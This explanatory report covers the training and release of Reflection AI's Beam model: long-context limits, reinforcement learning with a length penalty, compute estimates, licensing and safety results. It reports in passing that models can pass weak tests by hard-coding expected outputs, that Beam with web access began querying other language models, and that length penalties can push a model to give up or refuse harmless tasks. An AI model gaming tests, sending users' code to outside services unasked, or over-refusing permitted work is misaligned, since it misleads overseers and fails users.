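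A 256K figure for Beam's context window is also in circulation. It comes from one of two AI-written summaries of Reflection's announcement that visitors compare on SnipVote's *Beam* (2026). The other summary doesn't mention context length. The figure is almost certainly the AI's error, since Constantin reported one million tokens on the day of the preview and EconoTimes reported the same after the release. Beam's longest training sequences could plausibly have been 256K tokens, but the summary isn't evidence of that.

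Companies that host a model set their own context limits, often because of cost. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4's limit from 200,000 tokens to a million for some customers and charged more for requests above the old limit. A company hosting Beam has a similar reason to limit context length, since one full-length context needs a 36 GiB cache. Marshall names Reflection's free public beta and the hosting company Baseten as places to run Beam. It isn't clear what limit either one sets, so a customer who needs the full million tokens would need to check first.

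### How much of a long context a model can use

No long-context test of Beam seems to be public. Results for other models show that a model's usable length, over which it still answers well, can be far below its stated context length. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts the usual limit at a few hundred thousand tokens, but it cites no test, and the article is about a company that sells a longer context.

In the simplest test of long context, a model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. Many models do this almost perfectly, partly because the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence. NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, avoids this repetition. For example, the text might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model is asked who has been to Dresden. Most of the dozen or so models tested were advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens,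 but at 32,000 tokens most scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99% to 70%.

Other tests require a model to combine information from several places. Artificial Analysis (2025) built one around sets of real documents totalling about 100,000 tokens. Kimi K3 leads the current version, *AA-LCR v1.1*, with 88.7%. Like Beam's, Kimi K3's full-attention layers have no position encoding, according to Raschka. A model can therefore reason well over 100,000 tokens without position encoding in those layers, although Kimi K3's linear-attention layers may supply information about order that Beam has to get elsewhere. The test's documents, however, fill at most a tenth of Beam's context.

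Llama 4 Scout did much worse. In an April 2025 test by the fiction site Fiction.live, it scored 15.6% on questions about stories of around 120,000 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 90%. Scout was fairly weak in other respects too, so its attention design may not be the cause. But its advertised context of 10 million tokens clearly didn't indicate how much it could use.

OpenAI's MRCR test uses conversations of up to a million tokens that contain several nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem about tapirs. The model must repeat its answer to a particular one, such as the third. Google reported in November 2025 that, with eight such requests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% on average for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but 26% at a million. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%.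 Models that accept a million tokens can therefore differ widely in how well they retrieve information from texts that long.

MRCR would be an especially informative test of Beam because its requests differ mainly in their order, and Beam's global layers have no direct information about which of two similar passages came first. The test would also take little compute. Eight GPUs running at the average rate of Beam's pretraining could process a million-token prompt in about a minute and a half, and a hundred such prompts in about two and a half hours.

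## Reinforcement learning with a penalty on length

Microsoft AI, writing about MAI-Thinking-1, notes that pretraining and mid-training give a model broad knowledge but don't determine how it behaves, how it handles long tasks or how much computation it spends on an answer. Reflection worked on these three things in four weeks of reinforcement learning, rewarding Beam throughout for finishing tasks and penalising it for wasted tokens.

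### One rollout, from task to reward

Suppose the task is to repair a function that averages a list of numbers and crashes when the list is empty. The training system starts a sandbox, copies the code into it and gives Beam the bug report. Beam can only produce text, so it writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search the project for the function's name. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, runs the search in the sandbox and adds the output to Beam's context. In its next requests, Beam might open a file, change two lines, run the project's tests and declare the task finished.

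A separate program now checks the result. For code, it usually runs tests that the model hasn't seen, and the simplest reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Coding*, a talk on behalf of Reflection, Chowdhery (2025) says this execution feedback is what makes coding so useful for scaling up AI. The hard part is getting from occasional correct answers to reliable work across a whole engineering job.

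A model can pass weak tests by hard-coding the expected output for each tested input, and training will reinforce this as readily as a real fix. Keeping the tests out of the sandbox until the attempt is over makes this harder. Tasks that can't be checked automatically need another grader, often a second language model, and it isn't clear how Reflection handled those tasks.

### How the reward changes the parameters

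Reflection doesn't appear to have named its reinforcement learning algorithm. Nearly all the methods in use for language models are versions of the policy gradient, which in its general form is

change in parameters ∝ A · Σ ∇ log π(y_t), summed over the tokens y_t that the model wrote.

Here π(y_t) is the probability the model assigned to a token, given everything before it, and ∇ log π(y_t) is the change to the parameters that raises that probability fastest. A, the advantage, measures how much better the attempt went than expected. The sum leaves out text returned by the tools, because the model didn't write it.

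A common way to set the expectation is to average the reward over several attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the update makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely.

This is a crude way to assign credit. A successful attempt of 20,000 tokens may contain one clever edit and a long, useless search, and both get the same 0.75. The difference emerges only over many attempts, because the edit appears mostly in successes, while the useless search appears in successes and failures alike. That is one reason reinforcement learning needs so many rollouts.

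If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore try to choose tasks the model solves some of the time. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, a set of course notes on reasoning models, lists difficulty scheduling and filtering during training among the methods Moonshot AI used for its Kimi k1.5 model in 2025.

Most versions also limit how much one batch of attempts can change the model. PPO, which OpenAI introduced in 2017, compares each token's probability under the updated model with its probability when the attempt was made. With the usual setting, once a good token has become 20% more likely, PPO stops using the batch to make it more likely. GRPO, a 2024 method from DeepSeek, keeps this limit and uses the group average described above.

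The update rule's missing name may not matter much, because the tasks, the graders and the exact length penalty probably shaped Beam more than the choice between two related rules. The same course notes describe Open-Reasoner-Zero, a fully open project that trained a reasoning model with ordinary PPO and simple rule-based rewards.

### Mirror CLI, the harness Beam trained in

Beam did its training tasks in Mirror CLI (command-line interface), Reflection's own harness. A harness sets many details of every rollout, including the names of the tools, the format of requests, how much output comes back and how the model signals that it is done.

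Across 100 million rollouts, a model can learn these details as thoroughly as it learns to program. For example, one harness may require file edits to be written as the old lines followed by the new ones, while another requires a numbered list of changes. A model trained only on the first format will make more errors in the second, even though it can work out the correct code. OpenAI acknowledged this sort of dependence in 2025, when it advised developers to let GPT-5 edit files through a particular patch tool because that matched the model's training.

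The length penalty could make Beam more dependent on its harness. If Mirror CLI automatically cuts off long tool outputs, training would not reward Beam for requesting short ones. In a harness that returns full outputs, Beam's context would then fill with text it never had to handle in training. A developer can reduce this risk by training in several harnesses or by randomly varying tool names and formats. Anyone who plans to use Beam in another coding tool should test that combination.

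Some evidence suggests that Beam's skills transfer between kinds of task. *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Beam's browsing scores rose during a training phase with no browsing tasks. With web access, Beam also began to look for other language models and send them questions, and to use online text-recognition services to read documents. This is an encouraging sign that general habits such as searching and checking transfer, but it doesn't show how well Beam works with unfamiliar tools.

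Pogorelec recommends logging that behaviour before giving Beam access to a network. The length penalty could encourage it. If the penalty counts only the tokens that Beam writes, Beam can reduce it by handing part of the work to another model. Nothing published suggests that this is why the behaviour appeared, but a company sending confidential code to Beam would want to know where else that code might go.

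### A hundred million attempts

Four weeks on 10,500 GPUs is 25.4 billion GPU-seconds. Divided among 100 million rollouts, that is about 250 GPU-seconds each, or slightly less, since Reflection reports more than 100 million. This includes time spent updating the model as well as generating the rollouts. It isn't the length of a rollout, because a GPU works on many rollouts at once.

About 41 rollouts finished every second. If the average rollout lasted half an hour, mostly waiting for commands and tests to run, about 74,000 were in progress at any moment.

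Pogorelec reports that the rollouts drew on nearly one million training environments. Beam therefore attempted each one about a hundred times on average. With groups of eight rollouts, it would have returned to the same environment about a dozen times during the run. An environment is a task or family of tasks together with its files, tools and grader. A million is too many to build by hand, so Reflection must have generated most of them automatically, perhaps from public code repositories, where past bug fixes supply both the problem and the tests.

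Reflection also reports about 1.3 billion sandboxes, about 13 times the number of rollouts. The two figures cover different things, so each rollout didn't necessarily use 13 sandboxes. Marshall writes that the 1.3 billion includes evaluations and experiments, while Pogorelec describes them as sandboxes for training and grading. Some rollouts may well have used two, one for the work and a clean one for the tests. The other sandboxes could have been used for trial runs, benchmark tests and restarts, but the proportions aren't public.

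The sandboxes ran on ordinary processors. Marshall gives the peak as 883,006 virtual CPUs in 23 clusters on Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. A virtual CPU is a share of a processor that a cloud company rents out, usually half of one physical core. The peak was 84 virtual CPUs for every GPU in the reinforcement learning run. If each sandbox used four virtual CPUs, about 220,000 sandboxes could have run at once.

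Running so many sandboxes is difficult. SemiAnalysis' *RL Systems Mind the Gap* explains that starting a sandbox is one of the main delays in a rollout, and that the number of live sandboxes swings widely as attempts finish or the system abandons them. Models also do unexpected things, such as creating a million files, which can exhaust a sandbox's memory. The system has to detect this and recover.

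Distance adds a little more delay. If Beam's GPUs were all in SpaceX's data centre, its commands had to travel to another company's cloud and back. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a rollout with 100 commands takes five seconds longer, which is tolerable when a single set of tests can take minutes.

Some rollouts take a minute and others take hours. If all the GPUs had to wait for the slowest rollout before each update, most would stand idle. Asynchronous training is the usual solution: some GPUs keep generating rollouts while others update the model and periodically send out new weights. The drawback is that the rollouts always come from a version of the model a few updates old. Prime Intellect, an American company that trained the open model INTELLECT-3 this way, calls it the only practical way to scale up long agentic rollouts. INTELLECT-3 has over 100 billion parameters and was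 trained on 512 H200 GPUs. Reflection used about 20 times as many GPUs, of a newer and faster type, and almost certainly trained asynchronously too.

Pogorelec reports that, according to Reflection, Beam's scores were still rising when the run ended, even at this scale. This suggests the company ran out of time while training was still useful, though the scores might have levelled off soon afterwards.

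### How much compute the run used

Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300 GPUs at 360 quadrillion FLOP per second in BF16. That includes a feature that skips zeros in specially prepared matrices. Without it, the figure is half as large, or 2.5 quadrillion per GPU. If every GPU had worked at that speed for the full four weeks, the run would have used

25.4 billion GPU-seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second ≈ 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

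That upper limit is 19 times Beam's pretraining compute, and it would be twice as high in an 8-bit format. The true figure must be far lower, mainly because generating text uses a GPU's arithmetic units inefficiently.

Beam's sparsity adds to the problem. When a GPU reads an expert's weights from memory, it should apply them to as many tokens as possible before reading more weights. But each expert gets 8/256 of the tokens on average. If the system generates 1,024 tokens together, an expert receives about 32 of them, and the GPU does about 64 operations for each one-byte parameter. A GB300 can do about 310 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so these layers would run at a fifth of peak speed at best. Waiting for sandboxes, moving data between GPUs and reading the KV cache lower the rate further. Training on the finished attempts is more efficient, but even in pretraining, which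 is simpler, Reflection may have reached only 9% to 12% of the peak.

Counting tokens gives a better estimate of the compute. Generating a token and then training on it takes four times the 47 billion FLOP of one forward pass through Beam's active parameters, plus the compute for attention. The average rollout length is unknown, so the table gives estimates for several lengths, assuming 100 million rollouts, 48 query heads and one round of training on each rollout.

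| Average tokens per rollout | Reinforcement learning compute | Compared with pretraining | Both stages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 12% | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50,000 | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 32% | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 70% | 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 200,000 | 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 166% | 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP |

Reinforcement learning therefore took at least 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining but quite possibly did less arithmetic.

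Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, and report serious incidents, even if the model has an open licence. The total includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, so rollouts count toward it.

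For pretraining and reinforcement learning to reach 10^25 FLOP together, the average rollout would have to be about 230,000 tokens long. That seems too long for a model penalized for length, especially if the million environments included short problems in mathematics or programming. Mid-training and the safety training described below add some compute, but probably not enough to reach the threshold. Beam is therefore more likely to be below the threshold than above it, by a factor of about two. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

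### Why a simple penalty teaches a model to give up

Marshall gives no formula for the penalty, but a simple version shows why Antonoglou warned against applying it naively. Let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens. An attempt with a success rate of p and a length of L thousand tokens is then worth

p − 0.01 · L

on average. If Beam solves a task 60% of the time with 20,000 tokens, an attempt is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If it solves the task only 10% of the time, the attempt is worth −0.1. Writing "I can't do this" takes a handful of tokens and is worth almost exactly zero, so giving up pays better.

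The break-even point for a task that takes 20,000 tokens is a success rate of 20%. For one that takes 100,000 tokens, it is 100%, so even a model that always succeeds gets no net reward. The penalty therefore most discourages attempts at long, difficult tasks, which are the ones where a coding agent has the most to learn. This effect can also be hard to reverse, because once the model gives up on nearly every attempt, training has almost no successes to reinforce.

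Comparing attempts in groups creates a further problem when every attempt at a task fails. Without a length penalty, the advantages are all zero and the group doesn't change the model. With the penalty, shorter failures score higher, so the model learns to fail in fewer tokens. For example, two failed attempts of 10,000 and 30,000 tokens might get rewards of −0.1 and −0.3. Their average is −0.2, so their advantages are 0.1 and −0.1. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns these advantages into 1 and −1. A very small penalty would give the same values, so weakening the penalty doesn't help with such groups.

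Antonoglou told Marshall that Reflection avoided the trap with a very large amount of reinforcement learning, and that with enough of it a model learns both to solve the task and to stay brief. In the example, practice could raise the success rate from 10% to 60%, which would raise the value of trying from −0.1 to 0.4. The penalty would then favour the shorter of the successful methods. But the model has to keep trying long enough to improve. If the penalty discourages it from trying before then, more training would only make it more likely to give up, so Reflection must also have controlled when the penalty applied or how strong it was.

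Other developers have published several ways to do that. In 2025, Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette proposed penalizing length only in correct answers. In the example, a failure would then score 0 whatever its length, and a success of 20,000 tokens would score 0.8. At a success rate of 10%, an attempt would earn an average reward of 0.08, which is better than giving up. They also measured length relative to the other correct answers to the same question, so harder questions allowed longer answers. The drawback is that the method does not discourage long failures.

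A developer can also add the length penalty late, after the model has learned to solve most of the tasks, or fine-tune the model on examples first. *Correct Concise and Complete*, a paper from Amazon's research site, takes the second approach. It fine-tunes a model on worked answers, some of which come from generating several responses to each problem and keeping the shortest correct one. It then applies reinforcement learning with a length penalty to the model, which has already been trained on short, correct answers.

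### Whether brevity costs anything

Research partly supports Antonoglou's claim that Beam loses nothing by giving shorter answers. Reasoning models write a lot of text that doesn't help them, and in 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues traced some of it to the training method. The original form of GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each attempt, so it discourages each token of a wrong 10,000-token answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer. Models trained this way drift towards long wrong answers, and cutting that kind of text shouldn't make them perform worse.

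*Correct Concise and Complete* reports responses that are shorter than the original models' but equally accurate. It also argues that a fixed limit on reasoning can't achieve the best balance between length and accuracy, since some problems need more reasoning than others.

Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), however, write that rewards for short answers tend to make a model lose its ability to review its own reasoning, and that performance suffers. They added a second reward for keeping this habit and a small model that spots where the reasoning could have stopped. Together these cut the compute needed to generate answers by about 35% without a loss of accuracy. The problem therefore seems to come from using a length reward alone, and a more careful design can avoid it, at least for a reduction of that size.

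Larger cuts in length probably lower accuracy. In 2025, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck trained a small model to keep to a token budget set by the user. Each doubling of the budget raised the model's accuracy in mathematics by about the same amount. The RLHF Book notes point out that accuracy and response length also grew together during Kimi k1.5's training. This doesn't prove that longer responses caused the higher accuracy, but the budget experiment makes it likely that they caused some of it.

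Most of this research used models of a few billion parameters on mathematics problems with a single correct answer. Beam's tasks differ because an agent can save tokens not only by leaving out a digression, but also by not opening a related file or not running the full set of tests. If the grader doesn't check for the damage this might cause, training won't penalize these omissions. A user may later find that fixing the averaging function broke a report that depended on the old behaviour.

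The penalty could have made Beam both briefer and better than it would otherwise have been, because shorter rollouts take less time to generate and a team with four weeks and a fixed number of GPUs can run more of them. If the penalty halved the average length, the team could run roughly twice as many rollouts, and the extra practice might outweigh any harm from the shorter length. Antonoglou's claim is believable for the first large cut in wasted text, but less believable for every task and every further cut.

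### When two programs disagree about the same token

Reinforcement learning at this scale uses one program to generate rollouts as fast as possible and another to calculate the updates. Both run the same weights, but they may add numbers in a different order, group the tokens differently or use different number formats. Rounding then gives slightly different results, so the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token. This is called training-inference mismatch.

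The policy gradient is valid only if the attempts came from the model being updated. If the generating software assigned a token a probability of 0.010 and the training software assigns it 0.002, the token appears in the data five times as often as it should. Small errors also accumulate. If each token's probability is off by a random 1%, the probability of a 20,000-token attempt is typically off by a factor of about four.

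The router makes this worse in a mixture-of-experts model. If the eighth and ninth experts for a token score 0.5012 and 0.5010, a tiny difference in the incoming vector can reverse their order and send the token through a different expert. In a 2025 study of a model with 30 billion parameters, Wenhan Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of the routers' choices differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Training could collapse as a result. Beam has 49 expert layers, one more than that model, and twice as many experts in each.

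To fix this, they record which experts each token used during generation and make the training software use the same ones. In Beam this would take 392 one-byte numbers per token, or about 8 megabytes for a rollout of 20,000 tokens, which is easily manageable.

Another remedy accepts the mismatch and corrects for it. Each token's contribution to the update is multiplied by

w = min(π_train / π_gen, C),

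where π_train and π_gen are the probabilities from the two programs and C is a cap such as 2. In the example, w is 0.2, which cancels the fivefold overcount. The cap stops a few extreme ratios from dominating the update, at the price of a small bias. Feng Yao and colleagues proposed this version in 2025. It also helps with attempts from an older version of the model, which asynchronous training produces all the time.

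Developers can also try to remove the difference at its source. Penghui Qi and colleagues found in 2025 that switching from BF16 to FP16 shrank it considerably, because FP16 keeps 11 binary digits of each number instead of 8. But FP16 covers a much smaller range, so it overflows more easily. The same year, Thinking Machines Lab made the two programs' results identical to the last bit, but generation became slower.

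Deutscher reports that Reflection put particular emphasis on avoiding these mismatches, but doesn't say how. The word "avoiding" is only weak evidence that the company tried to make the two programs agree, since it is a single word in a news report. Reflection could have combined several of these methods, as they don't conflict. The emphasis is understandable because this kind of error produces no warning, and discovering it only after four weeks on 10,500 GPUs would be expensive.

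### Adding the safety training

Pogorelec writes that Reflection trained a separate model for safety and alignment from the same starting checkpoint, then combined it with the coding model by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate one or more teacher models. The student usually does this by adjusting its probabilities for the next token to match the teacher's. A developer can use the coding model as the teacher for programming tasks and the safety model as the teacher for requests such as help with a cyberattack.

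Distillation gives the student much more information than a reward does. In reinforcement learning, a rollout of 20,000 tokens receives a single number as its reward, whereas a teacher provides a full set of probabilities at every token. Distillation is therefore a relatively efficient way to combine skills that took a long time to learn.

Keeping the two apart may also have kept Beam from learning to refuse hard but harmless tasks. A refusal is very short, so if both had shared one reward, the penalty on length would have favored refusing just as it favors giving up. Separate training lets each model learn from a reward that suits it, although the combined model can still learn the wrong behavior in borderline cases, such as a request to test a company's own network for weaknesses.

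## What was released and what was withheld

On 16 October 2026, Reflection published the finished Beam model and much of the software needed to run and adapt it. The promised *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) followed in November. Together, these releases let outsiders use, inspect and modify Beam, but not retrain it from scratch.

### The release item by item

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Beam's weights in BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 | Released 16 October |
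| Tokenizer and configuration file | Released with the weights |
| DFlash 2, a drafter model that speeds up generation | Released 16 October |
| Settings for several serving engines, and fused kernels | Released 16 October |
| Recipes for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Released 16 October, partly by partner companies |
| Tools for measuring changes in capability and safety | Released 16 October |
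| Technical report | Published in November |
| Self-distillation recipes | Promised for "the coming days" |
| Beam Base, the model before later training | Not in the published lists |
| Training data, pretraining code, intermediate checkpoints | Not in the published lists |

The lists come from Deutscher and EconoTimes. A serving engine is the program that loads a model and answers users' requests. A fused kernel combines several calculations so that the GPU doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory.

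The recipes matter because changing all 501 billion parameters takes a large cluster. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. This method freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. Beam's query matrix in each layer has 5,120 × 6,144 entries, or 31.5 million. Two thin matrices of rank 16 would add 180,000 entries in total, or 0.6% as many.

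It isn't clear whether Reflection has released its self-distillation recipes yet. In self-distillation, a model learns from its own better answers, such as those it gives when it has a hint.

The technical report gives several details that the October posts left out. Pretraining text was 35% English web pages, 35% code, 24% science and mathematics, and 5% web pages in other languages. The optimizer was AdamC, a variant of AdamW. Reflection balanced the load across experts with a bias rule whose step size shrank to zero during training. The report also confirms the earlier estimates of 48 query heads and a layer width of 5,120.

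### Three number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that sets its exact value. BF16 uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. The usual FP8 format for weights uses 1, 4 and 3, so it has only 8 steps between 1 and 2, while BF16 has 128.

NVFP4, a format designed by NVIDIA, stores each number in four bits, enough for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. It works because each block of 16 weights shares a scale. If the largest weight in a block is 0.06, the scale is 0.01, and 0.06 is stored as 6. A weight of 0.034 becomes 3.4, rounds to 3 and comes back as 0.03. A weight of 0.001 becomes 0.1 and rounds to zero. The scale takes another 8 bits per block, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight.

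| Format | Size of the weights | GPUs that could hold them | Full-length contexts that fit in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,003 GB | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) | 3 |
| FP8 | 501 GB | Eight H100s (640 GB) | 3 |
| NVFP4 | 282 GB | Two GB300s (576 GB) | 7 |

The last column is based on 36 GiB of KV cache per context and leaves out the serving engine's own memory use, so the real numbers would be somewhat lower. A single GB300 has 288 GB of memory, which leaves almost no room for a cache. A desktop computer with 512 GB, such as the largest Mac Studio of 2025, could hold a four-bit version and serve one user slowly.

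The figure of 282 GB applies only if every weight uses NVFP4. Developers often keep sensitive layers in a more precise format, which would add little to Beam's size because the experts hold 98% of its parameters. Keeping everything else in BF16 would raise the total to about 294 GB.

Storing weights in fewer bits also speeds up generation, because the hardware reads less data per token. When serving one user, it reads about 47 GB of active weights per token in BF16, 23 GB in FP8 and 13 GB in NVFP4. Arithmetic is also faster in NVFP4, for which NVIDIA lists a peak of 15 quadrillion operations per second on its Blackwell Ultra chips, six times the BF16 rate.

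Deutscher notes that the smaller versions give up some output quality. The loss can be slight. When Nvidia converted DeepSeek-R1 from FP8 to NVFP4 in 2025, most of the model's test scores stayed within about a point. But those tests mostly asked for one answer at a time, while an agent may take hundreds of steps. If rounding caused one extra fatal mistake in every thousand steps, 18% of 200-step tasks would fail because of it. A company planning to run Beam as an agent has reason to compare the formats on its own long tasks.

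### How DFlash 2 speeds up generation

Once a GPU has read the weights from memory, it could process several tokens almost as quickly as one, as Samarin explains in *Speculative Decoding* (2026). But the model normally has to generate each token before it can start on the next.

Speculative decoding gets around this with a drafter, a small model that guesses the next several tokens. The large model then computes its own probabilities at every drafted position in one pass. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one and discards the rest. Beam's drafter, DFlash 2, has 1.93 billion parameters, about 8% as many as Beam uses per token.

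Beam doesn't check the draft for factual errors. The test is whether the tokens appear as often as they would if Beam had written them alone. Let q(x) be the drafter's probability for token x and p(x) Beam's. Standard verification accepts x with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "np" and "numpy". Beam gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%, but the drafter gives them 90% and 10%. The drafter proposes "np" 90% of the time, and verification accepts 7 of every 9 of those proposals, so "np" comes out 70% of the time. The rejected proposals, 20% of all cases, are replaced with "numpy". With the 10% of cases in which the drafter proposed "numpy", that token comes out 30% of the time, which matches Beam's probability.

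The same holds for any number of tokens. A token x is drafted and accepted with probability min(p(x), q(x)). The total chance of rejection equals the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens, so replacement adds max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which brings the total to p(x). A bad drafter therefore wastes time but doesn't change the answers, apart from small rounding differences. The guarantee fails if an operator loosens the acceptance rule to gain speed.

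This also means a company can fine-tune Beam and keep using the original drafter. The output will still follow the fine-tuned model, but the drafter will guess wrong more often, and the company may need to retrain it to get the speed back.

Older drafters generate their guesses one token at a time. *DFlash*, the project behind Beam's drafter, uses block diffusion to generate a whole block of tokens in parallel. LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* (2026) describes the other main idea in DFlash's first version, KV injection. The drafter receives information from the large model's internal vectors through its own keys and values, so a small network can use what the large one has already computed about the text.

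If each drafted token has the same chance a of acceptance, a block of k tokens yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens per pass of the large model. With seven drafted tokens and an 80% chance, that is about 4.2.

Beam's sparsity may reduce this saving, because the eight tokens checked in one pass may need different experts. If each token's experts were independent of the others', the pass would use about 57 of the 256 experts in each layer instead of 8. For a single user, it would then read about five times as many weights to produce only 4.2 tokens, making it slower than ordinary generation. Neighbouring tokens probably share many experts, which would improve the real result. With a hundred users at once, the server already reads nearly every expert on each pass, so checking the drafts adds very little reading. A busy service should therefore gain much more from DFlash 2 than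 a single user would.

Measurements on other models give a sense of what to expect. MindStudio reports that DFlash 2 produced 5.46 accepted tokens per pass on school mathematics problems with Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 5.02 for that model's built-in drafter. NVIDIA, which sells Blackwell GPUs, reports that the first DFlash let them serve up to 15 times as many users at the same speed per user, but this is a best-case figure. vLLM (2026), which develops a widely used serving engine, found in its own tests that the effect on throughput varied with the model, the drafter and the workload.

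The most useful caution for Beam comes from *DFly2* (2026), a Korean account of a rival drafter from Tencent. The drafter's headline speed-up of 4.2 times covers only the generation phase of one test. Including the time to read the prompt, the average speed-up on agent tests was 1.22 to 1.67 times, and some tests showed almost no gain. Drafting doesn't speed up reading, so if an agent spends half its time reading files and tool results, generating four times faster makes the whole task only 1.6 times faster. Reflection built Beam for long agentic tasks, which often involve a lot of reading.

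Long contexts also burden the drafter, which normally keeps its own cache. *Inkling NVFP4 DFlash* shows one remedy, a drafter from Thinking Machines Lab that works in blocks of 16 tokens and looks back only 4,096 tokens.

### What the licence allows

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell Beam without paying Reflection or publishing their changes. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also grants the right to use any contributors' patents that cover their work on Beam, but a user who sues claiming that Beam infringes a patent loses that right. Beam comes with no warranty.

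Meta attached more conditions to Muse Spark Open than Reflection AI did to Beam. According to Marshall, products built on Meta's model must display "Built with Muse Spark Open", and a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement to sell access to it as a service. A hosting company with $50 million in revenue could start selling access to Beam immediately, but would need to negotiate with Meta before selling access to Muse Spark Open.

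Such licence conditions may not be enforceable. Telnyx, a communications company that also hosts models, cites an argument by the law professors Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley that weights are machine-generated and functional, so there may be no intellectual property rights in them to license. Telnyx still advises customers to follow the terms. Enforceability matters less for Beam because its licence imposes few conditions.

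### What outsiders can't rebuild

The release fits Reflection's 2025 plan, reported by Particle News, to keep its data and full training pipelines private. The technical report explains much of the method, so the main gap is the material others would need to repeat or check the work.

Reflection writes that standard quality filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text it kept. Nobody outside the company can test this claim without the text, the proprietary page parser and the models used to judge quality.

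The report describes some of the findings from Reflection's ablations, which are experiments that change one thing at a time. Reflection tested changes on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It counted a change as real only if it altered the compute needed to reach a given prediction error by more than 5%. In the published findings, removing the learned scales from QK-Norm made the model worse on texts longer than those in training, and attention sinks worked less well than the output gate. Access to the small models would let researchers check whether these findings hold under other conditions.

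The Marin project publishes its data recipes, code and training logs, including those of failed experiments. On a much smaller scale, SeaWolf-AI released the data recipe, training code, settings, logs and intermediate checkpoints for Aether-7B-5Attn so that others could reproduce the model exactly.

Companies hold such material back partly because curated data is expensive and easy to copy, and a rival with Reflection's data and code could skip much of the work. According to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, OpenAI made the same choice, publishing weights but keeping its most valuable intellectual property private. Suppliers of commercial text seldom allow buyers to republish it. Publishing a dataset also makes it easier for copyright holders to find their work in it and sue.

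The main argument for publishing the training data is that outsiders could check it for personal information, copyrighted books or the answers to benchmark questions. Telnyx warns that weights alone may not satisfy rules on fairness, privacy or explainability in fields such as healthcare and lending. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, even for models with an open licence.

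Reflection AI also has a reason to publish more because it presents openness as a way to keep a small group from controlling powerful AI. Free weights partly serve that aim, since no one can take Beam away from its users. But those users still depend on Reflection, or another company with a large budget, for the next model.

The arguments about data licences and trade secrets are much weaker for Beam Base. Publishing it would expose little more about the data than the finished weights do, and would let researchers measure what reinforcement learning changed. Arcee did this with Trinity Large. VentureBeat reports that Arcee released a checkpoint from the 10-trillion-token mark, before any instruction tuning, partly so that companies in regulated industries could audit it and do their own alignment training.

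### Safety testing before release

Pogorelec wrote on 6 October that Reflection planned to publish its safety results alongside the weights, but the report came at least two weeks after them. The order matters for an open model because a company can't recall files that people have already downloaded.

Reflection filtered harmful content and personal information out of the pretraining text. It trained the separate safety model first on examples of reasoning about written safety rules, then with reinforcement learning on long conversations, agentic tasks and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

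The company assessed Beam for four large-scale risks (biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) and rated all four "Limited". Under Reflection's safety framework, this means that Beam neither shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor widens the range of threats much compared with similar open-weight models. Beam could therefore give an attacker real help and still be rated Limited if existing open models already gave the same help.

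Reflection built a test suite for everyday misuse, the Iris Safety Evaluations, which covers single questions, long conversations, jailbreaks and agentic tasks. Beam refused or safely redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. It probably complies with a larger share of harmless requests in normal use, since the harmless requests in such tests usually look suspicious.

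Reflection also states that Beam has the highest refusal rate among the open-weight models on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. Barring ties, the model on the frontier that refuses the most harmful requests must also comply with the fewest harmless ones. Beam is therefore the most cautious of these models, but not necessarily the best at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

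Wrongful refusals fell by 48.7% when Reflection increased the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the training setup the same.

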